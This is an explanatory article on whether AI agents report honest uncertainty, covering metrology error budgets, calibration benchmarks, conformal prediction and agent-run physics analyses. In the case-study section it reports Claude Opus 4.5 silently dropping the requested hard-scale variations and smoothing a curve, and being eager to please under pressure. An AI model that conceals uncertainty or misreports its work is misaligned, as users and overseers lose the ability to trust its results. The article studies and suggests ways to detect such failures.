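# Do AI agents report honest uncertainty in their quantitative work?

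## What an honest statement of uncertainty contains

An AI agent is a language model that works through tools over many steps, for example by writing and running analysis code. People now give agents data and a question, and the agents return numbers with error bars, confidence intervals or p-values. Whether these statements of uncertainty are honest matters because the person who asked for the work usually sees only the final result, where an error bar half as long as it should be looks the same as a correct one.

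Metrology, the science of measurement, has a detailed account of what a complete statement of uncertainty contains. Its main reference is *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008), known as the GUM, from the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), a body of eight international organisations. The GUM grew out of laboratory work, but its current introduction, OIML's *Guide to the expression of uncertainty in measurement* (2023), explicitly allows for measurements that are essentially computational. An agent that fits a model to a data file is doing something close to this.

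### The quantity and the doubt about it

A statement of uncertainty needs a well-defined quantity, which metrologists call the measurand. JCGM gives the example of a steel bar about a metre long. You have to specify the temperature and pressure to define its length to the nearest micrometre, but not to the nearest millimetre. Similarly, an agent estimating "the effect of a price rise on sales" needs to know which shops and how many months the estimate should cover. If the task doesn't specify these, the ambiguity is a source of uncertainty.

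The GUM defines uncertainty as a parameter that characterises the spread of values one could reasonably attribute to the quantity being measured. Uncertainty differs from error, which is the gap between the result and the true value. Nobody knows the error, and a result with a large uncertainty may happen to be almost exactly right.

Metrologists still disagree about how to define measurement uncertainty. According to JCGM's *28th Meeting* (2026), about 900 people attended a webinar in July 2025 on a proposal to redefine it as the doubt that remains about a value after measuring it. Two thirds of the roughly 450 who responded were in favour, though half also said they needed more justification, and the working group on vocabulary kept the old definition in its next draft. The choice doesn't affect the arithmetic below, but it matters for honesty because, under the proposed wording, the number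 is only a way of expressing the doubt, and may be a poor one.

### Components and where they come from

Uncertainty is usually reported as a standard uncertainty, which is the uncertainty of a result expressed as one standard deviation. In a made-up example with arbitrary units, an agent estimates a quantity at 10.0, while theory predicts 9.1 with negligible uncertainty. The agent has averaged 100 readings that scatter with a standard deviation of 2.0, so the mean has a standard uncertainty of 2.0/√100 = 0.2. The instrument's calibration certificate gives an uncertainty of 0.6 at two standard deviations, so the standard uncertainty from calibration is 0.3. The agent also has to assume a model to get from the readings to the quantity, and the defensible alternatives could move the answer by up to 1.04 in either direction. If there is no reason to favour any value within those bounds, the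 GUM's approach is to assume a uniform distribution and divide the half-width by √3, which gives a standard uncertainty of 0.6.

| Component | Basis for its size | Evaluation | Standard uncertainty | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical | Scatter of 100 readings | Type A | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| Calibration | Certificate | Type B | 0.3 | 0.09 |
| Model | Bounds on the effect of other models | Type B | 0.6 | 0.36 |
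| Combined | Sum of variances, no correlations | | 0.70 | 0.49 |

A list like this, together with any correlations between the entries and the way they combine, is an error budget.

Physicists usually sort the entries into statistical and systematic. Statistical uncertainty comes from finite data and shrinks as data accumulate, so four times as many readings would reduce the 0.2 to 0.1. Systematic uncertainty comes from calibration, modelling or method, and more readings of the same kind do not reduce it. Andrey Seryakov, a former CERN physicist who now studies the behaviour of AI models, illustrates this with two rulers he once bought whose centimetres had different lengths. Measuring a cube many times with one of them reduces the statistical uncertainty, but you can't tell from those measurements that the ruler is wrong.

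A large experiment can have hundreds of systematic uncertainties. *Setting Uncertainties*, a guide for users of open data from the ATLAS detector at CERN, describes some of them. The number of proton collisions in the data is uncertain by about 1%, and the detector calibrations have their own uncertainties. To estimate the modelling uncertainty, analysts switch simulation programs, or vary the settings within one, and see how much the prediction changes.

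The GUM divides the entries differently, by how someone estimated their size. A Type A evaluation uses the statistical analysis of repeated observations. A Type B evaluation uses anything else, such as certificates, handbooks, manufacturers' specifications, earlier data or scientific judgement. These types do not correspond to random and systematic components. If the calibration laboratory had found its 0.3 by repeating the calibration many times, that would be a Type A evaluation, but the calibration error would still shift every reading the agent took by the same amount. JCGM prefers to classify methods rather than components because a component that is random in one measurement can become systematic in another measurement that uses the first one's result.

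A Type B evaluation based on a good calibration certificate can easily be more reliable than a standard deviation computed from a small sample. For normally distributed data, JCGM puts the uncertainty of that standard deviation at 24% with ten observations and 76% with two.

But the two methods take very different amounts of effort for an agent. Fitting software prints a Type A standard error beside every parameter. *Statistics*, a review chapter for particle physicists (Cowan and Lista, 2025), explains that the standard deviations from a fit assume the hypothesis and the input errors are correct, and leave out the systematic error that follows if they are not. A bad fit can still produce a small error bar. An agent that copies the printed figure into its report would give 0.2 in the example above. Getting 0.3 requires looking up the certificate, and getting 0.6 requires considering what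 else the model could have been.

There is some disagreement about how rigorous that last step can be. Seryakov calls the evaluation of systematic effects an art with no mathematical foundation. The GUM holds that once someone acknowledges a possible offset and thinks it may be significant, they can describe it with a probability distribution, however crude, and include it in the calculation like any other component. These views are closer than they sound, because the mathematics starts only after a person or an agent has judged the size of the effect, and that judgement can be poor. ATLAS illustrates this with two simulations of a motorway, one with only cars and the other with cars and motorcycles, while the real road also has trucks. The difference between the simulations may be a poor measure of how far either is from the truth. The 0.6 in the example could be wrong for the same reason,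 but leaving it out amounts to putting in zero, which is a worse estimate.

### Combining the components

Suppose the result y depends on inputs x₁, x₂ and so on, with standard uncertainties u₁, u₂ and so on. Let cᵢ be the sensitivity of y to the input xᵢ (the partial derivative ∂y/∂xᵢ), and let rᵢⱼ be the correlation between the estimates of two inputs. The combined standard uncertainty u is then given by

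u² = Σ cᵢ²uᵢ² + 2 Σ cᵢcⱼuᵢuⱼrᵢⱼ

where the second sum runs over every pair of different inputs. The formula treats y as roughly linear over the range of the uncertainties. Where that fails, analysts add higher-order terms or simulate the whole distribution by Monte Carlo.

In the example every sensitivity is 1 and the correlations are zero, so u = √(0.04 + 0.09 + 0.36) = 0.70. Because the components add as squares, the largest dominates, and here the model term supplies nearly three quarters of the variance. Even an infinite number of readings, which would remove the statistical term, would only reduce the combined uncertainty to 0.67.

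The covariance terms are easy to forget and can matter a lot. JCGM gives the example of ten 1,000-ohm resistors connected in series to make 10,000 ohms, all calibrated against the same standard resistor, which has an uncertainty of 0.1 ohm. An error in the standard shifts all ten values the same way, so the combined uncertainty is ten times 0.1, or 1 ohm. Ignoring the covariance and taking the square root of the sum of squares would give only 0.32 ohm. In the running example, if the agent had used one reference dataset both to calibrate the instrument and to tune the model, and this produced a correlation of 0.5 between the two terms, the variance would increase by 2 × 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.18, and the combined uncertainty would be 0.82.

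Correlations also matter when an agent reports several numbers, because separate error bars don't show them. In an example from ATLAS, a simulation predicts 5 to 15 red balls and 5 to 15 green ones, but always 20 in total. An observation of 13 red and 14 green is within both ranges, but it is inconsistent with the simulation because the total is 27.

### Intervals and coverage

Many readers want an interval. To get one, the GUM multiplies the combined uncertainty u by a coverage factor k, which gives the expanded uncertainty U = k·u. If the distribution is roughly normal and the uncertainty itself is reasonably well known, k = 2 gives a level of confidence of about 95%. In the example, U is 1.4 and the interval runs from 8.6 to 11.4.

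Agents usually choose between two names for such a range, which mean different things. A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure that, if one repeated the experiment many times, would produce intervals containing the true value at least 95% of the time. For a 95% credible interval, which is Bayesian, the analyst starts from a prior distribution for the quantity, updates it with the data, and takes a range that holds 95% of the resulting probability. The 95% then applies to the particular interval reported, and it depends on the prior. JCGM avoids the phrase "confidence interval" for y ± U because it strictly applies only if every uncertainty component comes from a Type A evaluation, and two of the three components in the example do not. Mislabelling the interval is a small error compared with getting its width wrong.

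Coverage is the share of a procedure's stated intervals that contain the true value. Cowan and Lista stress that this frequentist probability has no meaning for one fixed interval, which either contains the true value or does not. Honest 95% intervals miss about one time in twenty, so a single miss doesn't show that an agent's intervals are dishonest. Testing whether they are honest in this sense requires many intervals from tasks where the right answer is known.

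If the agent leaves out the model term, the combined uncertainty falls to √(0.04 + 0.09) = 0.36, and nothing else in the report changes. The gap of 0.9 between the estimate and theory goes from 1.3 standard deviations, which chance would exceed about one time in five, to 2.5, with a p-value of about 0.013. A result that agreed with theory now looks like evidence against it. The interval that the agent labels 95% (±0.71, using the normal factor of 1.96) covers the truth only about 69% of the time. If the agent reports only the printed standard error of 0.2, the gap becomes 4.5 standard deviations and the coverage drops to about 42%.

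More data make this worse. With a hundred times as many readings, the printed error shrinks to 0.02, but the calibration and the model are as uncertain as before, so the "95%" interval contains the true value about 5% of the time.

These percentages are all averages over many analyses whose calibration and model errors vary as the budget assumes. Within one line of work, the model error may be the same in every analysis. If it happens to be zero, the ±0.71 interval covers the truth 95% of the time despite the omission. If it is 1.2, twice its standard uncertainty, the coverage is about 9%. An agent can therefore look well calibrated on a set of tasks because they share a modelling choice whose error happens to be small.

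### What it takes to preserve uncertainty

An uncertainty can get lost at several points between the data and the reader. To preserve it, an agent has four duties:

1. include every material component;
2. compute each component, and the combination, properly;
3. account for how it chose the analysis;
4. carry the result into the report.

An honest statement has to include only the material sources of uncertainty. JCGM allows an analyst to ignore a component whose contribution is insignificant. Because components combine as a sum of squares, a fourth term of 0.05 would raise the total in the example only from 0.70 to 0.702. OIML limits the duty to sources that "meaningfully contribute", but it also warns against ignoring dependencies without justification. Small terms can matter when they are correlated, since ten fully correlated terms of 0.05 add up to 0.5 and would raise the total from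 0.70 to 0.86.

Finding the sources of uncertainty that matter is often harder than estimating their size. Seryakov gave a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, a fixed poker hand and varied the opponent's name, with 400 runs for each name. With one male and one female name, he found a statistically significant difference in how the model bet and concluded that it was sexist. With ten names, he found that the bias was tied to particular names. He then changed the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is, and the bias moved to other names and in some cases changed direction. This was an informal experiment on a weak model, but his conclusions changed because choices he had expected to be irrelevant affected the results, not because of a problem with the statistical error bars.

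To compute the uncertainty properly, the analyst has to include the covariances already described. If a certificate quotes two or three standard deviations, or a 99% range, the analyst also has to convert that figure to one standard deviation before combining it with the other uncertainties. If an effect already shows up in the scatter of the readings, the analyst should not count it again in the budget.

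The combination formula takes the analysis as given, so the agent has a separate duty to be honest about how it chose the analysis. The agent might run five defensible models, get estimates between 9 and 11, and report the one closest to the theoretical value of 9.1. Even if all five error budgets are flawless, an uncertainty of 0.70 no longer describes how the reported estimate varies, because the agent picked that estimate for its value. Choosing what to report after seeing how favourable it looks is selective reporting, and no list of calibration and model terms will reveal it.

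Finally, OIML asks that a result be understandable and usable by its recipient and include everything needed for its intended use. Measurement standards contain detailed reporting rules based on this principle. Even a correct figure can fall short of it. If a report gives "10.0 ± 1.4" without stating k, the reader cannot tell whether 1.4 is one standard deviation or two. A correct interval in an appendix also does little good if the summary says that the data "contradict the theory".

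### Omission, concealment and padding

Two agents can both report "10.0 ± 0.36" and mislead the reader equally, but fail in different ways. One never considers another model. The other runs the alternatives, logs shifts of up to 1.04, and leaves them out of its report. JCGM accepts that an unrecognised effect cannot be included in the uncertainty, though it contributes to the error. It also says that its framework is no substitute for "critical thinking, intellectual honesty and professional skill". The first agent lacks skill, while the second lacks honesty, which better statistical training would not obviously fix.

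Judging whether an agent concealed uncertainty requires the record of its work as well as its report, but not a theory of what a language model intends. A workable test is whether a material component of the uncertainty appears in the agent's working and is missing from the report without explanation. This test may flag an agent that lost track of an early result during a long task, which is closer to carelessness than concealment. It can also miss an agent that avoided running an awkward check, because the record would contain no result to compare with the report.

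An incomplete statement of uncertainty can still be honest if it lists what it omits, as in "10.0 ± 0.36, statistical and calibration only; model uncertainty not evaluated." Model uncertainty is the largest term here, but a reader who knows it is missing can ask for it or hold off on declaring a conflict with theory.

An agent that makes every interval wide to avoid being wrong also misstates its uncertainty. If it doubles its uncertainty from 0.70 to 1.4, its "95%" interval contains the truth more than 99.9% of the time, and a real discrepancy of three standard deviations looks like an unremarkable 1.5. Coverage alone would not penalise this, so it has to be considered together with sharpness, the narrowness of the intervals. The scores that researchers use for intervals reward both for this reason. JCGM rejects the older practice of quoting deliberately "safe" uncertainties on similar grounds.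 Overstatement can lead people to throw away good products, and anyone who uses the result in a further calculation needs the best estimate of its uncertainty. JCGM also advises against widening the uncertainty to cover a known bias that the analyst could have corrected. A user who wants a margin of safety can still multiply a realistic 0.70 by whatever factor suits the decision, provided the factor is stated.

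## How well models judge the width of an interval

The largest entry in the example error budget was 0.6 for model uncertainty, which the agent set by judging how much the answer could change under other models. If 0.6 was right and the agent had entered 0.2 instead, the combined standard uncertainty would have fallen from 0.70 to 0.41, and the stated 95% interval would have covered the truth only about 75% of the time.

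In most tests of this judgement, language models give intervals for quantities they must estimate from their own knowledge. These tests are only indirect evidence about agents, which have data and can try other analyses. But the tests isolate the judgement of width, and the right answers are known.

### Eliciting and scoring an interval

Elicitation means getting someone to put their uncertainty into numbers. The usual way is to fix a probability, such as 95%, and ask for a lower and an upper bound. A researcher can also fix the range and ask for the probability, or ask for a whole distribution. In *OpenEstimate*, Renda, Ross and colleagues (2025) asked for whole distributions. They computed 178 statistics from datasets on health, salaries and company finance, and had each model choose a type of distribution for each statistic and set its parameters.

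The interval score, which the statistician Robert Winkler proposed in 1972, rewards both coverage and sharpness. For an interval from L to U with a stated probability of 1 − α, the score is

S = (U − L) + (2/α) × d

where d is the distance by which the true value falls outside the interval, or zero if it falls inside. Lower scores are better. For a 95% interval α is 0.05, so each unit of distance outside the interval costs as much as 40 units of width.

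Suppose the agent in the example reports 9.6 to 10.4, using only the printed standard error, and the true value is 9.1. The interval is 0.8 wide and misses by 0.5, so it scores 0.8 + 40 × 0.5 = 20.8. The wider interval from the full error budget, 8.6 to 11.4, contains 9.1 and scores 2.8.

| Stated 95% interval | Score if the truth is 10.1 | Score if the truth is 9.1 | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
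| 9.6 to 10.4 | 0.8 | 20.8 | 10.7 |
| 8.6 to 11.4 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 3.3 |
| 7.2 to 12.8 | 5.6 | 5.6 | 5.6 |

The averages assume that the truth is normally distributed around 10.0 with a standard deviation of 0.70. The narrow interval can score best on a single question, but over many questions it scores worst, and the padded interval in the last row also scores worse than the honest one. Statisticians call this kind of score proper, meaning that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. This also makes it a candidate for a training reward. When the questions range from percentages to populations, researchers often apply the score to logarithms so that the largest quantities don't dominate the average.

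### Intervals from a model's own knowledge

Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) introduced a benchmark called FermiEval in *LLMs are Overconfident*. It contains 1,000 Science Olympiad questions that ask for an order of magnitude, such as how many pounds of ants there are on Earth. Half of the questions are reserved for testing. The models gave each interval as two whole-number powers of ten, at stated confidence levels from 90% to 99.8%. The main tests used small, cheap models, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku.

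On average, the models' 99% intervals contained the answer about 65% of the time. Coverage also barely changed with the confidence level requested. GPT-4o-mini's intervals contained 63% of the answers at the 90% level, 59% at 95% and 64% at 99%.

Some of these misses may come from errors in the answer key. For a sample question about how many pennies it would take to cover Pennsylvania, the key gives 10¹³. But the state's area is about 1.2 × 10¹¹ square metres and a penny covers about 2.9 × 10⁻⁴, so the answer is roughly 4 × 10¹⁴. A model that answered "10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵" would be right but marked wrong. Such errors could also make coverage level off below the target. But they can't explain most of the gap, because Epstein and colleagues also built intervals from the probabilities that GPT-4o-mini assigned to each possible answer, and at the 99% level these covered 90% of the key's answers.

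Epstein and colleagues propose that coverage plateaus because models neglect the tails of their own distributions. In their account, a model's information about a question implies a probability distribution for the answer, but on each query the model uses only a random slice that holds a fixed share β of the probability, and treats it as the whole distribution. If the full distribution is well calibrated, a "99%" interval then covers the truth with probability 0.99β. With β at 0.65, coverage would be about 59%, 62% and 64% at the three levels, close to GPT-4o-mini's observed coverage.

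The theory is an assumption that fits the plateau, and other explanations might fit it too. It suggests a remedy, though: since the slice moves from one query to the next, you could ask for a 95% interval many times, then take the 2.5% point of all the lower bounds and the 97.5% point of all the upper bounds. Under the paper's assumptions, these provably converge on the right interval whatever β is. Repetition wouldn't help if the full distribution were in the wrong place.

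In a study of stronger models, a large part of the problem was that the intervals were centred on the wrong values. Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, asked eleven models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, 400 questions about personality traits, health and jobs. They computed most of the answers from raw data so that the models would have to estimate rather than recall a published figure. The 95% intervals contained the true value between 9% and 44% of the time, depending on the model and its settings. Larger models did better. Claude Opus 4.5's intervals contained the true value 43% of the time, compared with under 10% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

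On percentages from an American health survey, the models' median prediction was 18%, while the true median was 40%. With a bias that large, an interval has to be very wide to contain the true value. Some questions were also loosely defined. One asked what percentage of Germans are "extremely high in Conscientiousness", which depends on where you put the cutoff. That may be unfair as a test of knowledge, but ambiguity is a good reason to give a wide interval or ask what the question means. Some models asked, and the coverage figures exclude those responses.

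Models' estimates can be useful even when they are poor. Renda and colleagues found that the distributions from six models, all now old, were about as useful as five observations from the underlying data. The models' confidence was only weakly related to their accuracy, so a narrow distribution was weak evidence that an estimate was accurate. But combining o4-mini's distributions with five real observations did better than using those observations alone about 70% of the time, so an agent that has both a judgement and some data should generally use both.

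### Newer models and models with tools

*QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested eleven models on 1,000 forecasting questions, such as the size of the silver supply deficit in 2025. The models could search an archive of older news articles before giving a 90% interval. Coverage ranged from 61.5% for DeepSeek v3.2 to 79.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company. Coverage was much closer to the 90% target than in the study by Hobor and colleagues, but the questions are too different for a direct comparison.

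Coverage in Qin and Andriushchenko's tests also depended on the size of the answer. Most models' intervals contained more than 80% of answers between 1 and 10, but less than 65% of those above 100,000. GPT-5.4's coverage fell from 75% to 68% when the prompt did not specify a probability, so someone who asks an agent for "a range" without specifying one may get a narrower interval.

In *CausalDS*, the test closest to an agent's ordinary work, Leban, Saarinen and Sun (2026) generated artificial datasets from hidden models, so they knew the exact size of every causal effect. Twelve agents, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, analysed the data by writing code. The code usually computed the intervals with standard statistical methods, so the intervals didn't depend only on the agents' judgement. But the agents still had to decide which sources of error their code should account for.

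The newest agents often estimate an effect well but overstate how precisely they know it. Of 2,231 nominal 95% intervals, 39% contained the true effect. GPT-6 Astra, which had the best record on the yes-or-no questions in both of the benchmark's exams, reached 46%. Coverage was 79% when the agents could observe the relevant variables directly and 29% when they had to reconstruct some of them from very noisy measurements. In 72% of the misses, the estimate was reasonably close to the truth but the interval was too narrow. The median interval in this group would have needed to be 2.7 times as wide to contain the true effect.

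*Scalable Delphi* (2026) offers some more encouraging evidence. It used language models in place of the experts in structured expert elicitation, and reports accurate and calibrated estimates on three benchmarks and in three reproductions of expert studies. The structure may matter a good deal, though, and an agent that adds an error bar at the end of an analysis doesn't normally use such a procedure.

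### Difficulty and effort

Whether models are overconfident depends on the task. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested eleven models, including o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, on six sets of questions. Average confidence was 88%, while accuracy was 79%. But nearly all the models were underconfident on science trivia and reading comprehension, where they did very well.

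One of the six sets, LifeEval, varies the difficulty while keeping the task the same. Each question gives the model a person's sex and current age. The model guesses their age at death and states the probability that the guess is within a given number of years. American life tables supply the true probability. For a margin of one year, the models' average confidence was 34%, while the true probability was 10%. For a margin of twenty years, their average confidence was 81%, while the true probability was 92%. Confidence rose with the margin, but by less than the true probability did. Psychologists call this pattern of overconfidence on hard questions and underconfidence on easy ones the hard-easy effect.

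The five reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, did well on LifeEval overall, stating an average probability of 53.5% and being right 54.2% of the time. The six ordinary chat models stated an average of 66.5% and were right 52.8% of the time. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have seen the life tables in training. The format may also have helped, because the models only had to give a probability for a fixed range. If so, an agent might do better when asked "How likely is it that another model would shift this result by more than 1?" than when asked for bounds. This conjecture would be easy to test.

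The hard-easy effect is likely to make error budgets understate the total uncertainty. The entries that need judgement are usually the hard ones, where models tend to be overconfident. Excess caution about easy entries does little to offset this because the largest terms dominate the sum of squares.

Evidence on whether more reasoning helps is mixed. Hobor and colleagues found that models gave wider intervals at higher effort settings, but that coverage did not change significantly. This can happen when estimates are so far off that modestly wider intervals still miss the true value. The settings are also hard to compare because models answered different questions at different settings. DeepSeek-Reasoner ran out of tokens and gave no valid answer to 89% of the questions at low effort, but it answered all of them at high effort. In Qin and Andriushchenko's tests, by contrast, Claude Opus 4.5's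 coverage rose from 65% at low effort to 73% at high effort, although GPT-5.1 did best at medium. Models in those tests had background information on each question, which may have given them more to reason about.

An agent also has to judge its own results. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) asked models how confident they were in each of four mutually exclusive answers to a question. The four figures should add up to 100%, but the total was between 135% and 243% when the user supplied the answer, and between 198% and 315% when the answer appeared as the model's own. These were multiple-choice questions, but the results suggest that it may help to have the width set by a separate agent, which sees the result as someone else's.

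### Widening intervals with conformal prediction

If a model's intervals are consistently too narrow, you can measure the shortfall on old cases and widen the new intervals to match. Conformal prediction does this with a mathematical guarantee. Suppose an agent has given 80% intervals for nine quantities whose true values later became known, and now gives an interval of 9.6 to 10.4 for a tenth.

1. For each old case, work out how far the true value fell outside the interval. If it fell inside, use minus the distance to the nearest bound.
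2. Put the nine scores in order, for example −0.3, −0.2, −0.2, −0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 0.9, 1.3 and 2.4. Only four are negative, so the "80%" intervals covered the truth 44% of the time.
3. Multiply the target coverage by the number of old cases plus one, and round up if necessary. Here 0.8 × 10 = 8, so take the eighth-smallest score, 1.3.
4. Move both ends of the new interval outwards by that amount. It becomes 8.3 to 11.7.

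The guarantee comes from ranking the new case's score among the old ones. If the new case is of the same kind as the old cases, its score is equally likely to land in any of the ten places. It has an 80% chance of being among the lowest eight, and whenever it is, the widened interval contains the true value. This doesn't depend on how the model produced its intervals or on the shape of any distribution.

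Adding a fixed amount to every interval's width makes little sense when some answers are percentages and others are salaries. Hobor and colleagues therefore divided each error by the width of the model's interval, so that the correction multiplies the width.

Conformal prediction corrected most of the shortfall in coverage in both studies. In FermiEval, it brought coverage close to the stated levels, and the average interval score at the 99% level fell by 59%, from 293 to 119. In the study by Hobor and colleagues, coverage approached 95% for most combinations of model, effort and dataset. But the new intervals were typically 4 to 10 times as wide, because the method multiplies the full original width by 2 to 5 and applies the result on each side of the estimate. An estimate of "30%, plus or minus 5" would become 30% plus or minus somewhere between 20 and 50, which is more honest but may be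 almost useless to the reader.

The guarantee also holds only on average over cases. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, point out that a model can be well calibrated on a benchmark and badly miscalibrated on part of it. The hard-easy effect makes this likely here, because a single correction for all questions will tend to make intervals too wide on easy questions and leave them too narrow on hard ones. Separate corrections for each type of question would help, but each type would need its own old cases.

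A guaranteed 95% interval of finite width needs at least 19 old cases, and a 99% interval needs at least 99. Hobor and colleagues recommend at least 15 for each model and subject, but 15 is slightly too few for the 95% guarantee. The old cases also have to be exchangeable with the new one, meaning that nothing about their order or origin would reveal which case is new.

A one-off analysis rarely meets these conditions. An agent that estimates how a price rise affected one company's sales doesn't have 19 similar price rises whose true effects are known, and the true effect of this one may never be known. Where such cases exist, they may be easier than the open question, which is often open because it is hard. A new model version or a different prompt can also make the old cases out of date. The agent could instead correct its interval by running its analysis on simulated data with a known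 answer, but the corrected interval won't allow for sources of error that the simulation leaves out, such as trucks in a simulation of motorway traffic.

### The human record

People also give intervals that are too narrow. Around 1969, Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa asked Harvard business students for ranges that should contain unfamiliar quantities with 98% probability. A third or more of the true values fell outside the ranges, and about a fifth still did after the students received feedback on their results. FermiEval's models had a similar miss rate, about 35% with 99% intervals, although the questions were different.

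Expertise and careful measurement don't remove the problem. *Assessing uncertainty in physical constants* (1986), by Max Henrion and Baruch Fischhoff, compared historical measurements and recommended values of physical constants with later, more accurate ones, and found that physicists had consistently underestimated their errors. In 1941, for example, Raymond Birge recommended a value for the speed of light of 299,776 kilometres per second, with an uncertainty of 4. The modern value is 299,792, which differs from his by about four times the stated uncertainty. Several measurements from the 1930s had been close to Birge's value, so the small uncertainty looked reasonable at the time.

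Henrion and Fischhoff connected this record to psychological research on overconfidence, because assessing systematic error always involves some subjective judgement. An agent can therefore copy good scientific practice and still report too small an uncertainty, and human performance is a low standard for agents on this task.

People judge their own certainty better when they first consider what information they lack, and Michael and colleagues suggest that prompts or training that encourage such reflection could help models too. Testing can also help. Roger Cooke's method for expert panels first asks experts to give intervals for questions whose answers the organisers already know, then gives more weight to those who do well. Models are easier to test this way than people because a model can answer a thousand such questions in an afternoon, but the results are useful only if the questions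 resemble the judgement the agent will have to make.

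## Error terms that agents drop, miscalculate or get right

Tests of interval width show how well a model guesses the size of an uncertainty. In a full analysis, an agent can also calculate an uncertainty and then leave it out of the result.

### The missing hard variations

The clearest recorded case comes from theoretical physics. In an account that Anthropic published in March 2026, the Harvard physicist Matthew Schwartz describes supervising Claude Opus 4.5 through a research calculation in December 2025. He gave text instructions, and Claude did the algebra, wrote the code and made the plots. The calculation was about the C-parameter, a number that describes the shape of the spray of particles from an electron–positron collision. The C-parameter's distribution has a kink where the usual approximations break down, and Schwartz wanted a better prediction there, with an uncertainty band.

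The uncertainty in such a prediction comes from terms missing from the calculation, not from data. Physicists write the prediction as a product of factors: a hard function for the initial high-energy collision, jet functions for the narrow streams of particles that emerge, and a soft function for low-energy radiation. Each factor is an infinite series that they cut off after a few terms, and its value then depends on an energy scale that they have to choose. With all the terms, the choice would make no difference. So they change each scale, typically doubling and halving it, and treat the shift in the prediction as a rough guide to the size of the missing terms. Because the best scales vary along the distribution, physicists specify them as curves called profiles and vary the curves. They then combine the shifts into an uncertainty band, for example by taking the square root of the sum of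 their squares.

Schwartz asked for hard, jet and soft variations. Claude dropped the hard variations as too large and adjusted the curve to look smoother. Suppose the shifts had been 8% (hard), 3% (jet) and 4% (soft). The full band would extend √(64 + 9 + 16) = 9.4% on either side of the prediction, but without the hard term it would extend only 5%. Dropping the largest component also hides which part of the calculation most needs improvement.

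Physicists can have good reasons to limit a variation, for example if it pushes a scale into a region where the theory doesn't apply. Claude could have made that argument and shown both bands. Instead it delivered a plot that appeared to be what Schwartz had requested, which counts as concealment by the test suggested earlier.

By then, Claude no longer found any errors when Schwartz asked it to double-check its work. He found the problem by examining the work himself, and decided he had to check every step. He had Claude write out each calculation in full, then gave the calculations to GPT and Gemini to check. He took Claude through the field's standard cross-checks, kept asking it to look for errors until it found no new ones, and added a standing instruction to show each calculation or say "I don't know". These measures helped, but in a few places all three models missed the same terms.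 Schwartz also found that the paper's central formula was wrong, because Claude had copied part of it from a different physical system. An uncertainty band made by varying the scales in the wrong formula would not have covered this error.

The corrected plot looks similar to the faked one, so other physicists could hardly have spotted the problem from the picture.

This case shows that a capable model can remove an uncertainty the user specifically asked for, but not how often this happens. Schwartz ran one project with a model that is now a year old, and people are more likely to write about a striking failure than a routine success. He found Claude eager to please, and says that under pressure it would eventually give him the answer he seemed to want. If that is why it removed the uncertainty, agents may be most likely to shrink an error bar when the user has made it clear how the result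 should look.

### How agents built whole error budgets

The fullest test of agents that build complete error budgets comes from experimental particle physics. In *AI Agents Can Already Autonomously Perform Experimental High Energy Physics*, Moreno, Bright-Thonney and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 carry out six analyses of archived data. Five used data from ALEPH, a detector at CERN's former electron–positron collider, and one from CMS, at the Large Hadron Collider. The agents chose which collisions to select, which uncertainties to include and which statistical methods to use. The researchers' framework, Just Furnish Context (JFC), gives general instructions on how such analyses proceed and divides the work among agents. Each analysis took roughly ten hours.

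The agents found most of their uncertainty components in the literature. Before analysing any data, an agent had to survey two or three published analyses and go through a list of standard uncertainty sources. For the ALEPH work, it could also search hundreds of the experiment's old papers to see how physicists had evaluated each effect. Every final report includes a table that compares its uncertainty sources with those in the corresponding published analyses. Moreno and colleagues consider this one of the strongest aspects of the agents' work. Using the literature helps agents include known components, but it will work less well for a new kind of measurement, where nobody has compiled the list.

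The agents did not set every error term themselves. The prompt for the CMS analysis, which looked for Higgs bosons, told the agent to put a 10–15% uncertainty on the rate of Z boson production, the main background. Models often go wrong when they have to judge the width of an uncertainty themselves.

Six reviewer agents criticised the work, and an arbiter decided which objections the analysis had to resolve. The physics reviewer saw only the prompt and the results, so the framework's checklists could not influence it. The critical reviewer applied the checklists line by line and asked what a competing group would have that this analysis lacked. A third reviewer ran automatic checks, including some on uncertainty. For example, a non-zero prediction with zero uncertainty blocked the analysis, and the arbiter could not overrule that check.

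JFC also uses blinding, a practice in which physicists hide the data that contain the answer until they have settled the analysis, so that the answer can't influence their choices. The agents first worked with artificial data and then with a random 10% of the real data. The system then stopped until a person approved using the rest.

### Nine results compared with published values

Moreno and colleagues compared nine of the agents' numbers with published ones. For each, they calculated the pull, which is the difference between the two values divided by their combined uncertainty:

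pull = (agent's value − published value) / √(σ²_agent + σ²_published)

If the uncertainties are honest and independent, about 68% of pulls should lie between −1 and 1, and about 95% between −2 and 2. The last two columns of the table, calculated from the published figures, give the agent's uncertainty and its result's offset from the published value, both in units of the published uncertainty.

| Quantity | Published | Agent | Pull | Agent's uncertainty | Offset |
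|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z mass (GeV) | 91.1885 ± 0.0031 | 91.1638 ± 0.0402 | −0.6 | 13 | 8 |
| Z width (GeV) | 2.4951 ± 0.0043 | 2.4508 ± 0.0124 | −3.4 | 2.9 | 10 |
| Peak rate of Z decays to hadrons (nb) | 41.559 ± 0.058 | 42.47 ± 0.69 | +1.3 | 12 | 16 |
| Number of light neutrino types | 2.984 ± 0.008 | 2.864 ± 0.171 | −0.7 | 21 | 15 |
| Share of hadronic Z decays to b quarks | 0.2158 ± 0.0014 | 0.2142 ± 0.0228 | −0.1 | 16 | 1.1 |
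| Forward–backward asymmetry of b quarks | 0.093 ± 0.005 | 0.070 ± 0.025 | −0.9 | 4.9 | 4.3 |
| Weak mixing angle (sin²θ) | 0.2330 ± 0.0009 | 0.2369 ± 0.0047 | +0.8 | 5.2 | 4.3 |
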